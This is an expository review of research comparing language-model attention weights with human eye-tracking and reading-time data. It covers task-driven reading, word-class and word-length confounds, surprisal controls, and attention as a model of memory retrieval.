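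Reviewers raised several doubts about this argument, and the journal eLife published their comments with the replies. One reviewer pointed out that the study never derives the best distribution of attention for the task, because it fits the combination of the 144 heads to gaze data. A simple average of the heads, added in response, did better than the Attentive Reader but much worse than the fitted combination. Much of the agreement therefore depends on a combination that was not derived from the task.

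The same reviewer asked whether models trained on one kind of question would match people reading to answer that kind. The researchers trained their models further on either local or global questions. The models' prediction error on the validation data fell (for ALBERT, from 1.16 to 0.76), but their attention did not predict reading times any better. The researchers attributed this to the small number of training questions, 520 local and 280 global, compared with almost 88,000 in the original fine-tuning. That may be right, but the optimisation account would lead one to expect the models to become more similar to the readers as they improved at the task.

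Another reviewer noted that the models differ in size, training data and how they score answers, so it is unclear which property produces the match. The untrained transformers added in reply predicted reading times better than the Attentive Reader did, so some of the transformers' advantage must come from their structure, their larger number of weights or how they split words.

A third reviewer questioned the comparison itself, because reading times mostly reflect how long people need to process words, while a model's attention selects information. The authors replied that relevant words should matter to both readers and models. They attributed the effects of word features to pre-training, which makes models sensitive to predictability, and to the splitting of long words into tokens, which is unrelated to answering a question.

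The models also had information that the readers lacked. For each question, the researchers used the attention weights from the input that contained the correct answer, whereas readers saw the possible answers only after finishing the passage. Finding support for a given answer could favour different words than looking for an unknown one.

Zou and colleagues accept that human-like attention may not be the only good solution to the task. Their readers and models also had different objectives, since the readers lost money with every extra second while the models were trained only to answer correctly. A transformer computes attention weights for all words, so attending to a word takes no extra computation.

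### A model with a cost for every fixation

Hahn and Keller (2017), in *Modeling Task Effects in Human Reading with Neural Attention*, included such a cost in their model. They propose that readers balance how well they understand a text against how many words they have to look at. Their model, NEAT, is a recurrent network that goes through a text in order. At each word, an attention module decides whether the rest of the network receives the word or only a marker for a skipped word. For question answering, training minimises this quantity:

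loss = −log P(correct answer) + α × (share of words fixated)

The number α sets the penalty for each fixation. If a text has 100 words and α is 10, each fixation adds 0.1 to the objective, which the model tries to minimize. Fixating a word that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces the first term by 0.47, which outweighs the penalty. If a word would raise the probability only from 0.80 to 0.82, the reduction is 0.02, so the model does better to skip it. Unlike the 144 fitted coefficients, this objective produces a single pattern of attention for each task.

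Hahn and Keller had 20 people read 20 newspaper articles and answer a question about each. Half the participants saw each question before reading the article.

| | Question shown after the text | Question shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words fixated | 50% | 34% |
| Gaze duration | 261 ms | 211 ms |
| Total reading time | 338 ms | 263 ms |
| Correct answers | 70% | 89% |

People who knew the question looked at fewer words and spent less time on them, but still gave more correct answers. They slowed down in the middle of the text, where the answer was most likely to be, and surprisal had a smaller effect on their total reading times. The task was easier than the one with the RACE passages. In one example, participants had to name the state where a store's food sample had tested positive for bacteria, and the article described the event in almost the same words as the question.

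Knowing the question shortened even the first fixation on a word, so a goal can influence the early stages of reading. However, the extra time these participants spent on words from the correct answer appeared later. The coefficient for this effect was 70 for total reading time, which was significant, and 13 for gaze duration, which was not. This agrees with the finding that relevance mainly affects rereading, although with ten readers per group the experiment could easily have missed a small early effect.

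Hahn and Keller trained two versions of NEAT on about 380,000 pairs of news articles and questions. Only one version could use the question to select what to skip. The model's attention improved predictions of gaze duration beyond what surprisal, word length and other word properties explained. NEAT therefore supports the optimisation account more directly than the transformers do, at least for questions that readers can answer by matching words. The figures come from a conference talk, and the full study appeared in the journal Cognition in 2023.

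### Film plots and model performance

If human-like attention is the best solution to a task, models that attend more like people should give better answers. Sood and colleagues tested this with 32 film plots of about 200 to 250 words. They recorded the eye movements of 23 native English speakers under several conditions, but compared the models only with people who could see the plot, the question and five possible answers together. Each plot had gaze data from only about five such readers.

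The models were nine recurrent networks (LSTMs), nine convolutional networks (CNNs), which process short stretches of neighbouring words, and nine XLNet transformers. For the LSTMs and CNNs, more models answered correctly on plots where the networks' attention was closer to human gaze. The correlation between divergence from gaze and the number of correct models was −0.73 for the LSTMs and −0.72 for the CNNs. XLNet showed no significant relationship, although it was the most accurate, answering 91 per cent of questions correctly in the validation data compared with 84 for the LSTMs and 83 for the CNNs. The LSTMs' attention was also slightly but significantly closer to human gaze than XLNet's.

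The strong correlations for the older networks may be largely due to the choice of plots. Sood and colleagues selected 16 plots on which most LSTMs and CNNs had failed and 16 on which most had succeeded. Eighteen people read the harder set, with a task that also changed from plot to plot, and five new participants read the easier set. Any difference in gaze between the two sets could produce a correlation with the number of models that answered correctly, even if human-like attention did not help the networks.

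The result for XLNet still shows that the most accurate models need not be the closest to human gaze, at least as this study measured it. In the experiments with RACE passages, however, the transformers were both more accurate and closer to human gaze than a recurrent network. Zou and colleagues suggest that the choice of layer may explain such conflicting findings. Sood's team compared native readers with the last layer of a fine-tuned model, which follows question relevance, but question relevance affects native readers only weakly.

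*Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that a question-answering model performed better when given information about human gaze. Zou's team describes the gain as slight. It suggests that gaze carries some useful information about where answers are, but the researchers left comparing gaze with the model's own attention for future work.

### Searching for a relation

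The match between attention and gaze is weaker when people search for specific information and the model has not been trained for that task. Mouratidi and Poesio also tested their pre-trained models on ZuCo's relation search task, again with an instruction before each sentence, and compared the results with those for normal reading.

| Word score | Normal reading | Relation search |
|---|---|---|
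| BERT, mean weights of the first layer | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| BERT, gradient saliency | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, attention flow | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1, gradient saliency | 0.27 | 0.18 |

BERT's correlations fell by 0.12 to 0.15 with all three methods. The correlations for Llama's raw attention hardly changed, and in some layers they were slightly higher for the relation search, but they were lower to begin with. Mouratidi and Poesio conclude that pre-training does not prepare models for the selective attention of a reader with a goal. Someone searching for a relation behaves more like a person looking for an object in a picture, and familiar influences on reading, such as word frequency, can disappear.

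For BERT's first layer, the drop mainly reflects a change in how people read. In that layer, the instruction cannot alter the relative weights that one word of the sentence gives to the others. The instruction's words also attend to the sentence, so the name of a relation could slightly raise the scores of matching words. Otherwise, the scores depend on the same word properties in both tasks, while readers' eyes follow those properties less closely during a search. The comparison by Brandl and colleagues is consistent with this, since word rarity matched reading times less well in the relation search than in the film reviews.

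The change in goals may not explain the whole drop. The two tasks used different sentences, and readers skipped more words during the search, which can lower a correlation by itself.

### Working out the question from the gaze

A question affects eye movements enough that a computer can guess from them, with moderate success, which question a reader had in mind. In *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025) used data from the 180 OneStop participants who saw a question before each paragraph. All were native English speakers. Each of the 162 paragraphs had three possible questions, two about the same stretch of text and one about a different stretch. On average, a stretch covered 32 of a paragraph's 109 words.

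The best program was an encoder trained on eye movements, which received the text, a person's fixations in order and three questions. It picked the question the person was reading to answer 49.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. It identified the correct stretch of text 70.9 per cent of the time. Two of the three questions were about the same stretch, so a random choice of question would give the correct stretch with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9, or about 55 per cent. Between the two questions about the same stretch, the program chose correctly 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

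The program gave the correct question a higher probability when readers spent more time on the relevant part of the passage and less time before and after it. It also did better with readers who answered correctly. Native readers therefore adjust their gaze to a question, even though the average effect was small in the RACE experiments. Because Hadar and colleagues trained the encoder on gaze data, its success does not show that its attention weights resemble human reading.

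They also had language models write the question instead of choosing it. When other people's readings of the same paragraph were available, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, and a Gemini 3 Pro model given ten examples, came closer to the real question than models without gaze data. The advantage was smaller and less consistent with new paragraphs.

Two simpler methods performed at or barely above chance. They compared the time a person spent on each word with how close the word's meaning was to each possible question. Hadar and colleagues suspect that one person's reading times for a single paragraph are too noisy for this. Their successful encoder relied much more on the order in which people fixated the words than on other features of the fixations. Total reading times don't include that order, so studies that compare them with attention weights may miss much of how a question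 affects eye movements.

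## Which kinds of words get attention

People spend more time on content words (nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) than on function words (such as "the", "of", "she" and "because"), whether or not they have a question in mind. Content words carry most of a sentence's meaning, while function words mainly show how the content words relate to one another. BERT also gives more attention to content words. But content words tend to be longer, rarer and harder to predict, and these properties alone could explain much of the agreement between attention and gaze.

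### Content and function words in human reading

Luke and Christianson (2016), in *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, recorded 84 students reading 55 short passages, which later became the Provo corpus. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *EEGHyena2*, a paper on reconstructing text from brain activity, analysed data from 30 readers in ZuCo and ZuCo 2.0.

| | Provo, content words | Provo, function words | ZuCo, content words | ZuCo, function words |
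|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words skipped | 32% | 62% | 13.3% | 46.4% |
| Gaze duration | 261 ms | 216 ms | 240 ms | 205 ms |
| Total reading time | 314 ms | 245 ms | | |
| Chance of a look-back to the word | 18% | 23% | | |

The gaze durations are means for Provo and medians for ZuCo. Skipping rates are higher in Provo partly because Luke and Christianson counted a word as skipped if readers passed over it at first, even if they came back to it later. That may also be why readers returned to function words slightly more often, although they spent less time on them overall.

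To measure predictability, Luke and Christianson showed 470 other people the beginning of each passage and asked them to type the next word. On average, 13 per cent of guesses were right for content words and 30 per cent for function words. More than two thirds of people guessed correctly for only 5 per cent of content words and 19 per cent of function words.

Function words are usually short, common and easier to guess than other words, and each of these properties shortens reading time. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) estimated their separate effects on Spanish readers' total fixation time. A one standard deviation increase in word length went with a 0.27 standard deviation increase in fixation time. The same increase in surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable a word is, went with an increase of 0.087 standard deviations, and the same increase in frequency went with a decrease of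 0.066. With another list of word frequencies, surprisal and frequency had effects of about equal size, but length still had a much larger effect than either.

It is less clear whether word class has an effect of its own. Zhou and Liu found that readers skipped function words more often than content words of the same length, but function words of a given length are still likely to be more frequent and more predictable. *Time for a Change* (Jaeger and Boye, 2026) describes two large experiments in which Staub controlled for length, frequency and predictability. He compared content words such as "girl" and "money" with function words such as "these" and "would", and found no evidence that readers skipped the function words more often or looked at them for less time. *When function words carry content* (Vieira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Brazilian Portuguese.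 The remaining differences were mostly in how often readers skipped short words.

Jaeger and Boye object that the traditional classes are too mixed for such a test. They count a word as lexical if a speaker can emphasise or modify its meaning. "Before" is lexical because people can say "right before", while "with" in "penpals with anyone" is grammatical. By this criterion, more than half of Staub's function words were lexical. Jaeger and Boye compared the two groups in data from his first experiment and found that first fixations were about 3 per cent (6 milliseconds) shorter on grammatical words, and gaze durations about 4 per cent (9 milliseconds) shorter. Skipping did not clearly differ. The result is based on a few words, and three of Staub's content words ("girl", "people" and "think") had even shorter fixations than the grammatical words. At most, word class accounts for a small part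 of the difference of 35 to 45 milliseconds in the table.

### Attention within each word class

A model can separate content words from function words and still rank the words within each class poorly. Suppose reading times rank three function words 1, 2 and 3 and three content words 4, 5 and 6, while a model ranks the same words 2, 3, 1 and 5, 6, 4. The Spearman correlation is −0.5 within each class but 0.66 across all six words.

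Something similar seems to happen in BERT. On ZuCo's film reviews, Brandl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between BERT's attention flow and gaze over all words. Within single word classes, the correlation was only 0.12 for proper nouns and 0.16 for both nouns and verbs. Words in the same class differ less from one another, which usually lowers a correlation, but this cannot be the whole reason because the correlations for the E-Z Reader simulation were very consistent across classes. Another possible reason is that E-Z Reader uses the number of letters in each word, while BERT receives whole words or word pieces with no direct record of their length.

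Word rarity matched gaze well for prepositions, which are common and get little reading time, but it overestimated gaze on proper nouns. A name can be very rare in a general text collection without being hard to read.

Brandl and colleagues also divided the words into equal groups by how well a simple model could predict them from the four preceding words. The transformers matched gaze better for predictable words. E-Z Reader reached correlations with gaze of 0.3 to 0.4 even for the least predictable group, and on the film reviews the transformers did better than E-Z Reader only for words with a predicted probability above 0.03. Function words are more predictable than content words, so this may largely be the same finding as the weak results for nouns and verbs.

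*Eyettention II* (2026) compared E-Z Reader's simulated eye movements with real ones and found that the model underestimates the effect of word length and misses the effect of surprisal on reading times. It can still perform steadily because, among words that are about equally predictable, a simulation can do well if it gets the effects of length and frequency roughly right.

The methods also differ in which kinds of words they score highest. On the film reviews, human gaze and attention flow tended to rank a noun first. The small convolutional network that Brandl and colleagues trained for the task more often ranked an adjective first, which makes sense because the task is to judge whether a review is favourable. For the relation search, every method ranked proper nouns first, since the relations usually involve named people or organisations.

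Averaging over heads may hide further differences between kinds of words, because it combines heads that attend to different kinds. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) examined small models trained from scratch and found that a few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of the attention to function words, which readers are most likely to skip. By contrast, the rare-word head that Voita and colleagues found in translation models attends to words on which readers tend to linger.

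### Which word properties attention follows

Mouratidi and Poesio found that BERT's attention mainly follows word length, frequency and class, with higher scores for long words and content words and lower scores for frequent words. Llama's raw attention weights showed the same tendencies to a smaller degree, but its scores followed surprisal most under all three methods used to produce them.

The two surprisal figures are not quite comparable, because Mouratidi and Poesio took surprisal from whichever model they were testing, and only BERT uses the words on both sides of the one it predicts. Llama's attention may also correlate with surprisal partly because both depend on word position. Early words get more attention in a decoder, and they are harder to predict because there is less context. Luke and Christianson found that people were better at guessing words later in a sentence.

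### Could surface features explain the match?

BERT's attention and human gaze both favour long, rare content words, so the two would correlate even if they had nothing else in common. If word length were their only link and all relationships followed straight lines, the correlation would be:

correlation of attention and gaze = (correlation of attention and length) × (correlation of gaze and length)

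If attention and gaze each correlate with word length at 0.7, they would correlate with each other at 0.49 through length alone. That is as high as many of the results for ordinary reading. Word frequency and predictability can raise the figure further, so a correlation with gaze cannot by itself show that a model processes sentences as people do.

Differences between languages are consistent with this objection. Brandl and Hollenstein attribute the higher correlations for Finnish and Turkish to word length. Both languages build long words by adding endings, and readers skip long words less often, which is associated with higher correlations.

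#### Long words in several pieces

Summing the weights of a word's tokens favours long words even if a model has learned nothing, as the results for untrained transformers suggested. Suppose a tokenizer splits "an unfathomable old map" into six tokens: "an", "un", "fathom", "able", "old" and "map". A head that spreads its weight evenly gives each token 1/6, so "unfathomable" gets half the total and each of the other words gets 1/6.

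| Word | Tokens | Summed weight | Mean weight | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 120 ms |
| unfathomable | 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 480 ms |
| old | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 200 ms |
| map | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 200 ms |

The summed weights have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with these invented reading times, although the head does not distinguish between tokens. The mean weights are all the same, so they contain no information about reading time.

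*Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* and *OASST-ETC Dataset* both added up the attention weights. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) still adds up the weights each word receives.

Brandl and colleagues, and Mouratidi and Poesio, used the maximum instead, which removes the effect if attention is perfectly even. If the weights vary at random, a smaller advantage remains, because the highest of three random numbers is usually higher than a single one. For numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest of three averages 0.75, while a single number averages 0.5.

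Models also treat the pieces of a split word differently from separate words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that in the first two layers of Llama 2, the later pieces of a split word attend more to its earlier pieces than ordinary words do to the tokens before them. From layer 3 to layer 17, they attend less. The early layers apparently assemble the pieces into a word. This could give long words extra weight in the early layers, where attention usually matches gaze best, even if researchers do not add up the attention to each piece.

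### Removing the effects of text features

Researchers can test the objection by first accounting for text features and then checking whether attention explains any of what is left. Zou and colleagues predicted each word's reading time from its layout and word features, then subtracted the prediction from the actual time:

remaining time = actual reading time − time predicted from text features

The layout features were the word's screen position, line number, and paragraph number. The word features were length, log frequency, and surprisal from the 2019 model GPT-2 Medium. After the researchers removed the effects of these features from the reading times, the 144 attention weights still predicted what remained with a correlation of about 0.3. For pre-trained models, the correlation with the full reading times was about 0.5. When the researchers also removed the effect of question relevance,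 the correlation fell to about 0.2 but was still significant.

Attention explained about 9 per cent of the variance in reading times that the text features left over, and about 4 per cent after question relevance was also removed. The match therefore does not come entirely from the features that Zou and colleagues measured. More than 85 per cent of the heads improved the prediction of reading times when added to those features. With 800 passages and 25 readers for each, however, even a very small contribution can be statistically significant, so the high percentage is weaker support than it may seem.

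Mouratidi and Poesio's predictions of gaze allow a similar test. The table shows whether adding each attention score improved the predictions over their text-only baseline, which used word length, frequency, surprisal and word class.

| Added score | BERT | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Better in all conditions | Better in all conditions |
| Attention flow | Better in all conditions | Better in only one of four conditions |
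| Gradient saliency | Better in all conditions | Better in all conditions |

The four conditions combined two tasks, normal reading and relation search, with two ways of treating gaze, as separate measures or as one combined measure. For BERT, the attention score was the most important predictor whichever method produced it. Once the predictions included BERT's attention flow, word length and surprisal still contributed significantly, but frequency and word class did not, presumably because attention flow already contained most of that information. In relation search, word length was almost as important as Llama's raw attention.

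### What the controls leave out

The gain from adding attention in Mouratidi and Poesio's comparison may come partly from sentence length. They normalised both gaze and attention by sentence, which can make the two correlate through sentence length alone. They don't describe normalising word length or frequency this way, and they did not include sentence length among the text features. Attention could therefore improve the predictions just by indicating which words came from short sentences. Their baseline also lacked word position, which strongly affects attention in a decoder.

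Zou and colleagues avoided the first problem by comparing words within whole passages, and they also controlled for position. But they did not control for the number of tokens in a word. A rare name can split into several tokens while a common word of the same length stays whole, so controlling for length does not entirely remove the word-piece effect.

Both studies also assumed that each text feature has a linear effect on reading time. If reading time rises more steeply for words of more than ten letters, a linear control for length underestimates it for those words. Attention can then appear to explain the difference only because those words receive more attention weight. The same can happen if length matters more for rare words than for common ones.

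The controls also left out the preceding words, which can still affect readers after their eyes have moved on. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, the previous word's surprisal had about a quarter of the effect of the current word's. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) uses a stricter baseline that includes the length and frequency of the two preceding words. Another version gives each distinct word its own average reading time, so a model can improve the predictions only by accounting for differences between occurrences of the same word. This would be a demanding test for BERT's first layer, where a word's key depends only on the word and its position.

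Surprisal does not capture everything readers can predict. In Luke and Christianson's study, people guessed the exact noun only 17 per cent of the time, but 72 per cent of their guesses at those places were nouns. Partial information about a word's grammar or meaning made reading faster even after the researchers controlled for the predictability of the exact word. A head that responds to grammar could therefore help predict reading times beyond surprisal. That would be a more interesting similarity than one based on word length, but these controls cannot separate the two.

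### Reading times and short word sequences

The choice of language model for the surprisal control matters as well, because a model that predicts text better does not necessarily predict reading times better. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mainly reflect the statistics of very short word sequences. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. A unigram model uses only a word's frequency, a bigram model also uses the word before it, and a trigram model uses the two words before it. For example:

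bigram probability of "tea" after "hot" = (number of times "hot tea" occurs) / (number of times "hot" occurs)

Michaelov and Levy counted sequences of one to five words in six text collections, the largest with trillions of tokens. They correlated the resulting surprisal values with reading times in the Provo corpus. Unigram and bigram surprisal generally correlated best, and each further word of context lowered the correlation.

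They next examined Pythia, a family of ten decoders whose developers saved copies throughout training. Early in training, the Pythia models' predictions became more similar to those of n-gram models, and the Pythia models' surprisal matched reading times better. The match was close to its best after about two billion training tokens and then declined, although the models kept improving at predicting the next word.

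For every saved copy, Michaelov and Levy computed how strongly the model's surprisal correlated with bigram surprisal and with gaze duration. Across copies, these two correlations were themselves correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, a range that covers three model families and two sets of texts, Provo and the Agatha Christie novel. Many of the copies are not independent because they are successive stages of the same model, but the similar results across families make a coincidence unlikely.

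Timing is a possible explanation. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on, and preparing that eye movement takes more than 100 milliseconds. Michaelov and Levy estimate that readers begin preparing to leave a word no later than 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous word. At that point the brain is still activating the previous word's meaning, so it is unlikely to have worked out the whole sentence, but a bigram prediction only requires recognising the previous word.

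Michaelov and Levy cite evidence that longer contexts also affect reading, and they do not claim that people use only short sequences. They also cite evidence that better language models are better at predicting some other measures of language processing. At their best, the neural models matched reading times slightly better than the n-gram counts did. The models' surprisal might reflect simple relationships in meaning between words, or the models might just estimate the probabilities of rare sequences more accurately.

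Their study tested surprisal, not attention weights. But if gaze depends mainly on a word and its immediate neighbours, a model can match gaze well with little understanding of the sentence. This helps explain why BERT's first layer matches gaze so well. It also makes the existing controls less convincing. For Llama, Mouratidi and Poesio used the model's own surprisal values, but Llama was trained on far more text than the two billion tokens at which Pythia matched readers best. GPT-2 Medium is smaller but also uses long contexts.

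According to earlier work that Michaelov and Levy describe, stronger models assign relatively low surprisal to rare words, especially nouns and adjectives, and therefore underestimate how long people take to read them. BERT's attention favours rare content words, so attention could appear to explain reading time beyond surprisal only because it compensates for this underestimate.

Both attention studies controlled for word frequency, which reduces this problem but doesn't account for how often pairs and triples of words occur. Goodkind and Bicknell (2021), in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, found that bigram and trigram probabilities still predicted reading times after controlling for frequency and for surprisal from a strong language model. An attention head that compares neighbouring words could carry the same information. Adding bigram and trigram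 surprisal to the baseline would show how much of the remaining correlations of 0.3 and 0.2 comes from these short sequences.

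## Attention heads, rereading and memory for earlier words

Attention heads assign weights to pairs of words, so a single score per word leaves out which word each weight comes from. Readers also connect words that are far apart. When they reach a verb, they have to recall its subject, and sometimes they look back at it. Researchers have therefore compared attention weights with look-backs, which an eye tracker records directly, and with the retrieval of earlier words from memory, which they have to infer from slower reading or mistakes.

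### Retrieving a word by its features

According to the theory of cue-based retrieval, people can focus on only one to three items at a time, so they often have to retrieve earlier words from working memory. The current word supplies cues, such as the features "subject" or "plural". Memory compares these cues with all stored items at once and returns the best match. If several items match, retrieval can take longer or return the wrong one, which psychologists call interference.

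Suppose someone reads "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous was complaining". At "was complaining", the reader needs to recall its subject, "the resident". But "the warehouse" is also a subject, so it matches one of the cues for finding the right noun. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Van Dyke compared this sentence with one about a resident living near a dangerous warehouse. People read "was complaining" faster in the second sentence, where "warehouse" is not a subject.

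Interference can also speed up reading. Readers slow down at the wrong verb in "The key to the cabinet are on the table", but they slow down less if "cabinet" is changed to "cabinets". One explanation, adopted in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (Timkey and Linzen, 2023), is that readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake and do not notice the error because "cabinets" matches the plural verb.

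Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, proposed that transformer attention works like this kind of retrieval.

| Cue-based retrieval | Attention head |
|---|---|
| Cues from the current word | Query |
| Features of the stored words | Keys |
| Match between cues and features | Attention score |
| The best-matching word | A mixture of values, in proportion to the attention weights |

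Earlier computer models of cue-based retrieval used a few features that researchers chose by hand, whereas a language model learns its queries and keys while learning to predict the next word.

Ryu and Lewis looked for heads in GPT-2 that connect verbs with their subjects. They then measured how widely such a head spreads a verb's weight over the earlier words:

attention entropy = −sum over earlier words of (weight × log₂ weight)

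If a verb puts 0.9 of its attention weight on its subject and 0.1 on another noun, the entropy is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if it puts 0.5 on each. Higher entropy means the head separates the subject less clearly from its competitors. In a head specialised for subjects, entropy varied as the interference theory predicts. GPT-2's surprisal also reproduced the finding that people read ungrammatical verbs faster after a matching noun.

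### A model with one head

The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. Timkey and Linzen objected that if each one performs a retrieval, the model makes far more retrievals at every word than the one or two that the psychological theory allows. They built a recurrent network with a single attention head, which collects information only from earlier words because a reader doesn't need to retrieve the current one. They trained 15 copies on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, and ten of them also learned to label each word's grammatical role.

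They tested the network on materials from an experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg, in which people memorised a verb and then judged whether it could continue a phrase. "Cuts" is a poor continuation of "The drawer with the handle really", because drawers do not cut. People accepted it more often when the phrase contained "knife" instead of "handle". Similarly, they accepted the plural verb "open" more often after "handles" than after "handle". Timkey and Linzen assumed that people notice the problem when they retrieve the true subject, so they predicted rejections from this ratio:

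subject's share = weight on subject / (weight on subject + weight on other noun)

The subject's share of attention fell when the other noun matched the verb in number or in meaning. When the noun matched in both, the two effects added together, as they did in people.

The head and human readers matched less well in the sizes of the effects. Without a misleading noun, people rejected the verb 75 to 90 per cent of the time, while the subject's share of the head's attention was 0.53 to 0.56. The head often spread its weight over many earlier words instead of selecting one. A match in number also affected the head more than a match in meaning, a difference that appeared neither in people nor in the network's surprisal.

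In GPT-2, one of the heads that Ryu and Lewis identified responded to a match in number but not in meaning, and another did the reverse. Either head alone would have shown only half of the human pattern. The experiment measured people's judgements about verbs they had already memorised, so it is weak evidence of how long they would have looked at each word.

### Spread and shift of attention in ordinary text

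Comparing attention heads with ordinary reading requires one measure that covers all the heads. In *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, Ryu and Lewis (2022) computed attention entropy for every word of a text and reported that it predicted reading times independently of surprisal. In *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, Oh and Schuler (2022) considered that predictor weak and developed stronger ones.

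Oh and Schuler measured the spread of attention as its entropy divided by the maximum possible for the number of earlier tokens. That maximum rises from 1 bit with two earlier tokens to 4 bits with 16. They also left out each token's attention weight on itself and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1.

Their most successful measure of shift adds up how much the weights change from one token to the next:

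shift = sum over words of |weight now − weight one token earlier|

If the weights on three earlier words change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the shift is 1.0. The entropy stays the same because the weights have only changed places.

Oh and Schuler computed both measures separately for each head in GPT-2's last layer and then combined the heads. They also multiplied the attention weights by the lengths of the vectors that the words contribute, as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed. This reduces the influence of attention sinks and generally improved the predictions.

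The reading data came from two sets. The first contains key-press times from 181 people who read stories word by word. The second contains go-past times from ten people whose eye movements were tracked as they read newspaper editorials. A word's go-past time runs from the first fixation on it until the eyes move past it to the right, so it includes any time spent looking back at earlier words. The table shows how much reading time changes when each measure increases by one standard deviation, along with the effect of surprisal from the same analysis.

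| Reading data | Attention measure | Its effect | Effect of surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, key presses | Spread | 6.87 ms | 2.56 ms |
| Stories, key presses | Shift | 6.59 ms | 2.82 ms |
| Editorials, go-past time | Spread | Not significant | 4.22 ms |
| Editorials, go-past time | Shift | 1.05 ms | 3.81 ms |

Both attention measures had more than twice the effect of surprisal in the key-press data, but shift had only about a quarter of surprisal's effect in the eye-movement data. People who press a key cannot look back and have to rely on memory, which may be why measures of retrieval work better in the key-press data.

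Spread and shift have a correlation of 0.9, so in practice they are largely the same signal. Adding shift to an analysis of the key presses that already included spread did not significantly improve it. Shift was higher at nouns that end the subject of a sentence, where the reader moves on to what the sentence says about that subject.

Oh and Schuler added up the values for the pieces of a split word, so the word-piece effect may account for some of these results.

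Yoshida and colleagues repeated the test on the same stories with stricter controls, including the frequencies of two- and three-word sequences. They compared a standard transformer with a Transformer Grammar, a model that builds the grammatical structure of a sentence as it goes along. After completing a phrase such as "the blue bird", the grammar model combines it into one vector, and later words attend to that vector instead of the three words.

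An increase of one standard deviation in the standard transformer's attention spread was associated with 1.8 milliseconds of extra reading time, compared with 2.9 milliseconds for the grammar model. Both effects are small, since the average reading time was 335 milliseconds. Each model explained some variation that the other did not, so Yoshida and colleagues suggested that people retrieve both individual words and whole phrases.

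The grammar model had an unfair advantage because the researchers gave it the correct structure of each sentence from the start. Readers often cannot know this structure until they reach later words. But Yoshida and colleagues got similar results when they used several candidate structures that another program had built word by word.

The evidence from eye movements remains weaker. In the 2026 poster *Aggregated Transformer Attention Measures Predict Reading Times Beyond Surprisal*, Mielczarek and Kallmeyer tested four attention measures on go-past times from the Provo corpus. The measures were entropy, shift, how far back the weights reached, and how much weight went to words the model had not recently attended to. Each added roughly 3 milliseconds per standard deviation, about a third of the effect of surprisal.

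These gains were largest when Mielczarek and Kallmeyer computed a measure for each head and then averaged the results. When they averaged the heads' weights first, the effects were weaker, and the effect of entropy was no longer significant. Averaging the weights first can create uncertainty that no single head has. For example, if one head puts all its weight on "resident" and another puts all its weight on "warehouse", each has an entropy of 0, but their average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 1 bit.

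None of the four measures remained significant once Mielczarek and Kallmeyer controlled for a word's position in the sentence. Dividing the measures by context length also removed the effects. The uncorrected measures tend to rise from word to word because there are more earlier words to attend to. Mielczarek and Kallmeyer point out that the demands on memory may also rise through a sentence, so controlling for position could remove a real effect.

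Oh and Schuler controlled for position and still found effects in the key-press data, as did Yoshida and colleagues. For eye movements, only the small effect of shift in the editorials has been shown to remain after controlling for position.

### Predicting look-backs from pairs of words

Go-past time includes look-backs but does not show which word the eyes returned to. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* compares attention weights with the look-backs themselves. Its data come from 52 native English speakers who read 148 sentences from five science articles in a brain scanner, one sentence at a time. One recording was incomplete, so the analysis of eye movements covers 51 people.

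The researchers adapted the method that Gao and colleagues had used to study model size and instruction tuning. They counted how often each person's eyes jumped from a later word to an earlier one, then used all the heads in a layer to predict the count for each pair of words. A ten-word sentence has 45 such pairs, and the sentences had 7,421 in total.

They tested the regression on each of the five articles in turn, after fitting it on the other four. They chose the layer without using the test article.

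One study tested whether training on images as well as text makes a model process text more like humans do. It paired text-only models with vision-language models built from them and gave both models in each pair only text.

| Text-only model | Vision-language model | Further training | Better at predicting look-backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | All of the language model | Vision-language model (p = 0.007) |
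| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | DeepSeek-VL-7B | All of the language model | Vision-language model (p = 0.002) |
| Mistral-7B | Idefics2-8B | Small adjustments to the language model | No significant difference (p = 0.171) |

In a smaller pair of Qwen2 models, the vision-language version also did better (p = 0.021), but its R², a measure of explained variance, was only 0.0015 higher. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the models in any pair for brain activity averaged over the whole cortex.

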